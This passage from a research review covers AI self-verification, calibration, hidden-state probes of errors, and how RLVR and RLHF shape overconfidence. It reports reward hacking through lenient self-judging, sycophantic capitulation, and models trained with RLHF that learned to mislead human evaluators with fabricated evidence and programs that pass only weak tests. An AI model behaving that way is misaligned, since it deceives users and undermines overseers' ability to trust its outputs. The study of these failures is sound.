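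*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports evidence more favourable to solver training. When versions of Qwen3-4B-Base were trained with checkable rewards in five subject areas, the ability to verify solutions emerged without being rewarded. But this ability depended heavily on the task and the training method, and training on all five areas together badly weakened the model's judgement of individual steps.

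### Judging its own solutions and other models' solutions

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The prompt always presented the solution as a student's answer, so a model was not told when it was judging its own work.

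Their measure, verifier gain, avoids the weakness of raw accuracy. It assumes that the solver keeps producing solutions until the judge accepts one, and it asks how much more often the accepted solution is right than an ordinary one. With $a$ for the solver's accuracy, $F$ for false acceptance and $T$ for the share of right solutions that the judge accepts,

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a$$

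A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The second judge in the opening example accepts 72 right solutions and 2 wrong ones, so 97.3% of its accepted solutions are right, a gain of 7.3 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also ran the procedure with 12 models and up to ten attempts per problem, and the calculated gains predicted the real ones well.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families. The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 to study the effect of reasoning training. In both families, post-training reduced the gain from judging a model's own solutions. Models accepted more wrong solutions, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. Post-training increased the gain from judging other families' solutions, especially for Qwen3.

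The first gain fell partly because solving improved. If a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, its gain is 30 percentage points with a solver that is right half the time, but only 7.3 with one that is right 90% of the time. Post-training raised Qwen3's solving accuracy by 35.4% on average, which left much less room for improvement. The rise in false acceptance is better evidence of a problem because the false acceptance rate is calculated without the solver's accuracy.

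### How shared errors could produce this pattern

A model that counts the multiples of 15 twice in the divisibility problem will probably make the same mistake when it checks its solution, and so accept 53. A model from another family may have different weaknesses and avoid this mistake, in which case it will get the correct answer, 47, and reject the solution.

Shared errors can also raise the false acceptance rate even if the model judges solutions as well as before. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong, 20 through slips and 30 through misunderstandings. When checking its work, it catches every slip but no misunderstanding, so it accepts 30 of the 50 wrong solutions, or 60%. Training then removes 18 of the slips and 12 of the misunderstandings without changing how the model would judge any given solution. It now accepts 18 of the 20 remaining wrong solutions, or 90%.

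When judging other families' solutions, the base and post-trained models assessed largely the same set, so the improvement there must come from the judges. Post-training therefore seems to have made the models better at judging in general, while making the remaining errors in their own solutions harder for them to detect. Some of the improvement may also come from following the judging instructions more reliably, since base models often follow them poorly.

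Lu and colleagues tested whether judges miss errors they share with the solver by measuring how similar the two models' solutions were as text. Judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, and across model families the gain from verification fell as similarity rose. This supports the shared-error explanation, but solutions can also look alike because they share a style, and the test doesn't separate the two.

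The researchers also suggest that reasoning models gain little from a further check because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me verify" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from distilled DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But such phrases are weak evidence that a model has found and removed its errors, as Kang and colleagues' counts of reflections show.

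Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to GRPO, which the developers used for both Qwen families. But the comparison reflects all the training between the base model and the released one, so it can't isolate the effect of GRPO. Kang and colleagues classify Qwen3-8B as a distilled model, so some of the effect may come from imitating another model's reasoning.

Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in factual and scientific questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid by applying the rules, but checking an obscure fact usually requires knowing it, and a model that got the fact wrong probably doesn't know it.

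### How self-verification is trained

The program that scores answers in RLVR can label the model's solutions "correct" or "wrong" to provide training data for judging. The model then sees the problem and the solution without the reference answer and gives a verdict, which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label. This needs no human ratings, but the label depends only on the final answer, so the training teaches the judge to accept a solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out.

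When no reference answer exists, a model could also supply its own labels. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model such training as driven by the gap between a model's ability to judge solutions and its ability to produce them, though they measure the model's uncertainty and not its correctness. A model trained on its own labels can increase its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains a model partly on its own verdicts, therefore treats false acceptance as a particular risk and adds examples with known labels to counter it.

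Even with reliable labels, the proportion of correct solutions in the training data affects what the model learns. If 90% of the solutions are right, calling everything correct earns an average reward of 0.9, so the model gains little by learning to find errors. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the same strategy earns 0.5. Chen and colleagues balance each training batch this way and drop problems on which every attempt failed.

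Even when a batch has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a judge can still score above 0.5 by rejecting solutions to problems that look hard. Duo and colleagues prevented this by balancing the examples for each problem. They collected 16 solutions per problem, eight from each of two models, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so the problem itself gives no clue to whether a solution is right.

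Chen and colleagues compared training a model only to solve problems, mixing solving and judging in each training step, training it to judge before training it to solve, and alternating between the two.

| Model size | Solving only | Mixed | Judging, then solving | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

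The figures are average solving accuracies. Alternating scored highest at every size, but it beat solving alone by only 0.9 to 2.5 points, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judge training takes extra computation.

*V1* (2026) trains a model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs, using test results as labels. It includes a pair in the scoring training only if at least one of the two programs is correct. This limits the model's ability to earn an easy judging reward by writing bad programs and giving them low scores.

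### Solving and judging in one response

Separate judging tasks are expensive, so Pan and colleagues had the model write its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer in a single response. They call the method FABSVer and used it to train Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics problems. A properly formatted response earns one reward for the answer and verdict together:

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "wrong" |
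|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the verdict "correct" earns $p$ on average, and the verdict "wrong" earns

$$0.5p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.25p$$

The verdict "correct" has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one third. A model that estimates a 40% chance that its answer is right should therefore still call it correct, so the reward favours false acceptance. It does not encourage deliberately wrong answers, since such an answer with an honest verdict receives 0.25, and an honest attempt has an expected reward of at least 0.25.

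Early in training, the models judged almost all their answers correct, and their judgments became more accurate only because more of the answers were right. When problem-solving improved more slowly, the accuracy of the judgments rose above that of the answers. Pan and colleagues infer that the models could increase their reward at that stage only by learning to recognise their errors.

They compared FABSVer with reinforcement learning for solving alone, using results published in an earlier study. The table shows the 7B models. The last column is the score FABSVer would have reached by always giving the same verdict, whichever scored higher.

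| Test | Solving only: right answers | Solving only: correct verdicts | FABSVer: right answers | FABSVer: correct verdicts | FABSVer: best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
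| Minerva | 34.2% | 37.3% | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

The solving-only model's verdicts were right only slightly more often than its answers, which would happen if it accepted nearly every solution. If it accepted all its right solutions, it rejected only about 8% of the wrong ones on average. Before training, the base model solved 17.5% of the problems and gave correct verdicts about half the time. The model thus seems to have gone from judging solutions almost at random to accepting nearly all of them, much like the leniency that Yu and colleagues measured.

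FABSVer clearly did better on three of the five tests than it would have by giving every solution the same verdict. It did no better on AIME and much worse on Minerva, where it must have accepted many wrong answers. Its average of 73.7% correct verdicts, against 46.6% for the model trained only to solve problems, therefore exaggerates how well it recognises errors. Part of the improvement also comes from a separate change to the training algorithm. Without that change, the average was 71.1%.

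### Assessing proofs

A program cannot check an ordinary written proof by comparing its last line with a reference, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as a verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed each proof's problems and predicted its score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

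A verifier can predict the right score for a flawed proof while listing flaws that do not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to assess whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. When they added its assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

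Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs. At first, when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that the model also earned credit for an accurate assessment of its own proof. For a properly formatted response, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

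Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. With $m$ equal to 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model gives itself 1 | Model gives itself 0.5 | Model gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, the model gets the highest reward when the score it reports matches the verifier's. If a proof is equally likely to deserve 1 or 0, both verdicts get the same reward on average, so this reward, unlike FABSVer's, does not favour claiming success when the model is unsure. A correct proof gets a far higher reward than an honest admission of failure, which encourages the model to repair flaws that it finds.

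Shao and colleagues tested the model's self-assessments on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, the model wrote and revised 32 proofs, and the researchers selected the one it had scored highest. Their own verifier gave the selected proofs significantly higher scores than the average proof, but its judgements had also shaped the model's training. Errors that both the model and the verifier overlook would not lower these scores.

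In a much larger search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Mathematicians checked the best proofs from that search, and their checks are independent evidence that the proofs were good. Shao and colleagues report that, on problems the model did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs, but they do not give a false acceptance rate based on the mathematicians' judgements.

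### What is missing at larger scale

DeepSeekMath-V2 is much larger than the models in the controlled comparisons. Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained pairs of up to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 but only 14 billion for Qwen3, the family with the larger changes. Shao and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with other developers' systems, but not with a version trained without the reward for self-assessment.

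These papers therefore leave open whether training a frontier model only to solve problems makes it better at judging its own solutions. A good test would measure how often the model accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones, before and after the training. It would use a fixed set of the model's older solutions to show whether its judgement had changed, and its new solutions to show how many of its current errors it still accepts.

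## Do a model's internal states hold more about its errors than it reports?

A model may be confident in a wrong answer because nothing in its computation distinguishes that answer from a right one. Alternatively, its hidden states may contain a sign of the error that isn't reflected in its stated confidence. Training the model to report its internal signals more accurately can help only in the second case.

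### What a probe can show

Researchers look for unreported knowledge with probes, small classifiers trained on the hidden states of answers labelled right or wrong. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the hidden state at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of fitted weights, $b$ is a fitted constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability $p$ that the answer is right.

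A successful probe shows that information about a model's errors can be read from its internal states, but not that the model uses this information. The probe was trained on labels to extract the information, and the model's later computation may not depend on it.

The information may also be about the question rather than the answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty would predict a 90% chance of a correct answer for every easy question and 40% for every hard one. Its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC would be 0.77, although it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same difficulty.

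### Probing the answers inside a chain of thought

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed the intermediate answers that reasoning models write before their final one. They used QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning, and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each chain of thought at paragraphs containing phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each segment and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged segments without an answer into the nearest segment that had one. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the end of each segment.

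The table gives AUROC and then ECE for probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME 2025 | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

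When training and test questions came from the same source, the probes mostly did well, though not quite as well as Zhang and colleagues claim. They say AUROC was above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1, but AUROC on KnowLogic was 0.67, and 6 of the 24 ECE values across all models were between 0.10 and 0.14.

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH worked on the other set too, but none of the three was well calibrated on AIME. A probe trained on older AIME problems had an ECE of 0.10 there. That probe's precision and recall suggest that about 12% of the model's intermediate answers on AIME 2025 were right, compared with 71% in the GSM8K training data and 77% in the MATH data. Probes trained on easier problems therefore probably overestimated how often answers were right, much as models do when they state their confidence on hard tests.

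QwQ-32B's GSM8K probe classified 83% of answers correctly but identified almost none of the wrong answers. Its probes on MATH, AIME and KnowLogic separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

### Predicting an answer and deciding when to stop

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict an answer's correctness before R1-Distill-Llama-8B had finished writing it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a segment, 69% halfway and 79% at its best. Labelling every answer correct would have scored about 77% if the test answers resembled the training ones, so these accuracies are weak evidence that the probe can predict correctness early. Every segment after the first also follows an earlier answer, and Kang and colleagues found that models usually repeat their earlier answer. The probe's predictions may therefore partly reflect whether an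 answer the model has already written is correct.

The probe was more clearly useful for deciding when the model should stop reasoning. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer whose predicted chance of being right exceeded a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | – |
| Probe above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

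With a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the researchers used a similar number of tokens but stopped after a fixed number of answers. The probe was therefore identifying which answers were safe to accept.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes correctness but doesn't use that information efficiently. Another possibility is that its training didn't encourage it to stop sooner, because it learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long traces and imitation doesn't penalize length. The experiment also measures how well the probe recognises right answers, so it can't show whether the model could use the same signal to repair wrong ones.

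### Detecting errors or recognising hard questions?

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested how much a probe adds to information available without hidden states. They collected 144,000 chains of thought from each of two Qwen3 models, mostly on hard mathematics problems. They compared a probe, a small transformer that read the hidden states step by step, with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, including sentence length and how often the model checked or backtracked.

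| AUROC for predicting a correct final answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe after controls | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The controls removed the part of the probe's score that could be predicted from trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The remaining score was still well above chance, so the probe was not just detecting hard questions. But its advantage over the text features was less than 0.04, below the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful gain.

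*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger advantage of 0.20 over text-based detection, with a linear probe reaching an AUROC of 0.95. The probe already reached 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text. A probe can't detect an error that the model hasn't yet made, so this early signal must reflect something else, such as the difficulty of the question or a poor choice of approach. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from the strength of their text classifiers. When Subhnil and colleagues used a simpler classifier on their text features, the AUROC fell to between 0.74 and 0.76.

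### Which errors the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues also divided wrong attempts by whether the model could still have recovered. They stopped each trace at many points and had the model continue from there several times. If $V_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that reach the right answer, then the best remaining chance is

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

They counted an attempt as lost at the first step where $V^*_t$ was 0.1 or less. In the divisibility problem, a model might correctly list 33 multiples of one number and 20 of the other, then write that the lists don't overlap. If it almost never reaches the correct answer, 47, after writing that sentence, the attempt counts as lost at that step.

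The next table shows how often the probe missed each kind of failure, that is, rated a wrong answer at least 50% likely to be right. The shares in the second column are calculated from the published counts.

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong attempts, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance from the start | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable at the end | 9% | 49% | 47% |

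The probe was best at catching errors the model might well have avoided on another attempt. It missed most errors on problems the model couldn't solve, as one would expect if the model lacked the knowledge to recognise those errors.

The high miss rates partly reflect the 50% cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's attempts were right, so a calibrated probe should usually predict success. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. The pattern also depends on how the researchers trained the probe. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, used the same hidden states and tended to give lower scores to attempts lost partway than to recoverable ones. The states therefore contain some information about lost attempts that the first probe didn't use.

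Finding the step at which an attempt was lost was harder. A rule that always picked the same relative position in the trace came within two steps for 46.9% of lost attempts by the 4B model. A probe trained to find the step averaged 46.3%, and none of its ten versions beat the rule. Averaging five versions gave a small advantage under one training setup but no clear advantage under the other. On the 8B model, a different probe scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

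The hidden states may still contain the location despite these failures. The researchers read about half of the final-step states from an earlier step because of an indexing bug. Their labels were also noisy because they used only 4 to 16 continuations per point.

### Does reinforcement learning create the information?

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether RLVR strengthens internal signals of error by following OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints. They took grade-school problems that the model had solved and planted an arithmetic error in an early step of each solution, such as adding 3 to one of the numbers. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to tell the hidden states of corrupted solutions from those of clean ones.

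For that type of error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear gain, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The variation in AUROC was smaller than the margin of error. Results for two other error types were similarly stable, although one may have had a slight trend. For that one, a straight line explained 34.5% of the variation between checkpoints, which would be statistically significant in an ordinary regression on 13 points, but the researchers report no significant drift.

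They also trained classifiers on the hidden states to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were near chance at the reasoning steps. Training had therefore changed the hidden states, mainly where the model wrote its answer.

This study provides little evidence about larger reasoning models. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study can't show what changed at the start of RLVR. The model had one billion parameters, wrote short solutions and improved by only 3.3 percentage points. Planted errors may also produce different internal states from errors a model makes because it misunderstands the problem. In another test with more examples, AUROC reached 0.98 at one layer, which left almost no room for improvement.

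Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal, because a probe worked much better on R1-Distill-Llama-8B than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the probe for the instruct model had at most 1,000 training examples, with one answer per problem, while the probe for the reasoning model had 6,259. The reasoning model was also distilled, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, but its probes had worse Brier scores than those for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on three of the four datasets, so it doesn't clearly show a benefit either.

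### How a signal could reach the stated confidence

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, to state better-calibrated confidence on factual questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but average stated confidence fell from 86.9% to 40.3% and the reported expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The reported starting ECE must be too low, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training.

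The correlation between the model's stated confidence on a question and how often it answered that question correctly over repeated attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52, so the improvement was more than a general drop in confidence.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the internal change behind this improvement using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its earlier layers to show which confidence figure each would produce. Before training, the last layers produced high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they shifted many wrong answers towards low confidence. Training barely changed the overall arrangement of hidden states at the confidence figure, and it changed the model's word choices most at that figure. The researchers infer that training sharpened an existing signal rather than building a new one.

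That inference is plausible, but a small but important change could leave the overall arrangement almost intact. A probe on the untrained model provides more direct evidence. The probe flagged 86% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones, based on its published precision and recall. A classifier using surface features of the response flagged 96% of wrong answers but also 83% of right ones. The hidden states therefore contained useful information before the training. Some of that information may have been about how hard the questions were, since the model's accuracy ranged from 12% to 64% across the five datasets.

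To show that a model uses such a signal, researchers must change the signal and observe the effect. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports four interventions, none of which corrected the model's errors. In one, the researchers inserted hidden states from correct traces into wrong ones, which made the text incoherent and reduced accuracy to 0%. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and does not cause the model's behaviour. But the failed corrections don't rule out that a model could use the signal to lower its stated confidence, which wouldn't require finding the right answer.

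### Missing or unreported knowledge?

The best evidence for unreported knowledge comes from comparing a probe with stated confidence on the same answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found stated confidence uninformative where its probe reached 0.95. In the RLVR models that Damani and colleagues trained, the probe beat stated confidence by 0.18 AUROC on mathematics but by only 0.05 on HotpotQA. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with stated confidence, so their results show what can be read from a model's internal states but not how much of it the model leaves unreported.

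The calibration training by Guo and colleagues also favours this explanation, since stated confidence became much more informative while accuracy barely changed. However, the training scored the model's confidence against correct answers, so the model could also have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

Missing knowledge better explains the errors that probes miss, especially on problems a model can't solve from the start. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better probe might find a signal, but the probes tested so far suggest that accurate reporting would solve only part of the problem. The probe of the mathematics-trained RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.65, so even if the model had reported exactly what the probe could read, it would still have ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about a third of comparisons.

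## Do verifiable rewards avoid the distortions of training on human approval?

A program that compares a model's answer with a reference gives no credit for tone, flattery or displayed confidence, all of which can sway a human rater. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) therefore removes one known cause of overconfidence. But it does little to correct habits the model already has, and many released reasoning models have also been trained on human approval.

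### How approval-based training affects calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate probabilities. Approval-based training lacks this property because it rewards whichever response raters prefer.

The best-known early evidence of damage to calibration is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites it among reports that post-training degrades base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions. Post-training includes all training after next-token prediction, so comparing a model before and after it doesn't show which step did the harm.

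*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different training steps. The base model and a version with only supervised training were better calibrated than the third version, which had also gone through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. In this model family, then, most of the loss of calibration came from training on preferences.

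Those results concern how often a model gives an answer, not the confidence it states. To find out why models overstate their confidence, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They appended either a low confidence score (0 to 3) or a high one (7 to 10) to responses from a reward-model benchmark. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version of the same response, whether the response was good or bad. When a good response had a low score and a bad response had a high one, the reward models chose the bad response far more often than they did without the scores.

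Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B in two ways with an uncorrected reward model. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the prompts did not ask for confidence. In the other version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. The table shows results when the model answered directly, without a chain of thought. The last column is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is an upper bound on the model's average stated confidence.

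| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maximum average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| CommonsenseQA | RLHF with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | Before RLHF | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 | 87% |
| TruthfulQA | Ordinary RLHF | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.544 | 89% |
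| TruthfulQA | RLHF with confidence prompts | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.525 | 99% |
| MMLU professional subjects | Before RLHF | 48.0% | 0.431 | 0.518 | 91% |
| MMLU professional subjects | Ordinary RLHF | 50.5% | 0.408 | 0.494 | 91% |
| MMLU professional subjects | RLHF with confidence prompts | 50.1% | 0.495 | 0.498 | 100% |

The model was already overconfident before RLHF, and ordinary RLHF barely changed that. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues write that RLHF raised ECE. For Mistral-7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of six datasets, each time by less than 0.02. Calibration clearly worsened when the reward model scored responses that included a stated confidence. Llama3-8B then seems to have stated nearly full confidence every time, and AUROC fell to about chance. A reward model's tendency to score confident responses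 higher therefore matters most when the training prompts include a request for stated confidence.

### Why raters reward agreement

Approval-based training can also encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also abandoned correct answers after stating high confidence in them. In a separate test, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

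To see whether raters encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels which response people had preferred. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points.

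*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest preferences for validation often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Even a small preference can have a large effect, because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes approval-based training as a trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The standard solution gives the relative probability of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt:

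$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{\beta\,(r_1 - r_2)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. If raters prefer an agreeing response over a correct one 56% of the time, the usual reward model gives the agreeing response a reward 0.24 higher. A starting model that agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise answers correctly will then agree 46% of the time after training with $\beta = 5$ and 74% with $\beta = 10$.

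Real reward models also reward truthful responses, which discourages agreeing with a false belief. When Sharma and colleagues applied stronger selection to responses using the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Training can teach a model to mislead the people who check its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models and had people evaluate their outputs from before and after training. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs.

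For the reading questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. Human approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points. False acceptance is how often evaluators approved a wrong output, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

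| Task | Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of task evaluations | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

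In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from an automatic check rather than human ratings. They had too few human evaluations to train a reward model for programs, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, and it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the starting model's wrong program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of them. A verifiable reward can therefore produce the same distortion as human approval if the check is weak.

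### What an accurate check removes

Wen and colleagues also ran the experiment with the best available check. The reading model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for writing a program that passed every test in the benchmark. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than in the main experiment. Evaluators of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence that an accurate check avoids much of the harm, although it comes from two small models and 160 questions per task.

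This follows from the formula for amplification. Suppose two responses to the divisibility problem both end in the right answer, 47, but only one flatters the user. An accurate check gives both a reward of 1, so the exponent is zero and their relative probability stays the same as in the starting model. The same is true of two responses that state 95% and 60% confidence in the same answer.

Verifiable rewards remove the pressure to flatter and to sound confident, but they don't remove any flattery or overconfidence the model already has. If the starting model states 95% confidence three times as often as 60% when it answers 47, the ideal RLVR solution keeps that ratio for that answer. In real training, stated confidence can still drift.

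In Wen and colleagues' second experiment, the check did not cover the reading model's arguments. Training improved the model's choices but did not make its arguments convincing, and evaluators often marked that they were unsure. An unconvincing argument for a right answer is less dangerous than a convincing one for a wrong answer, but it does little to help someone decide whether to trust the model.

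RLVR could also work against sycophancy directly if its training problems included incorrect suggestions from users. If a user wrote "I think the answer is 53" when the correct answer was 47, a model that agreed would earn a reward of 0, and one that answered 47 would earn 1. Ordinary mathematics problems contain no such suggestions, so they give the model no practice at resisting them.

### Sycophancy before and after RLVR

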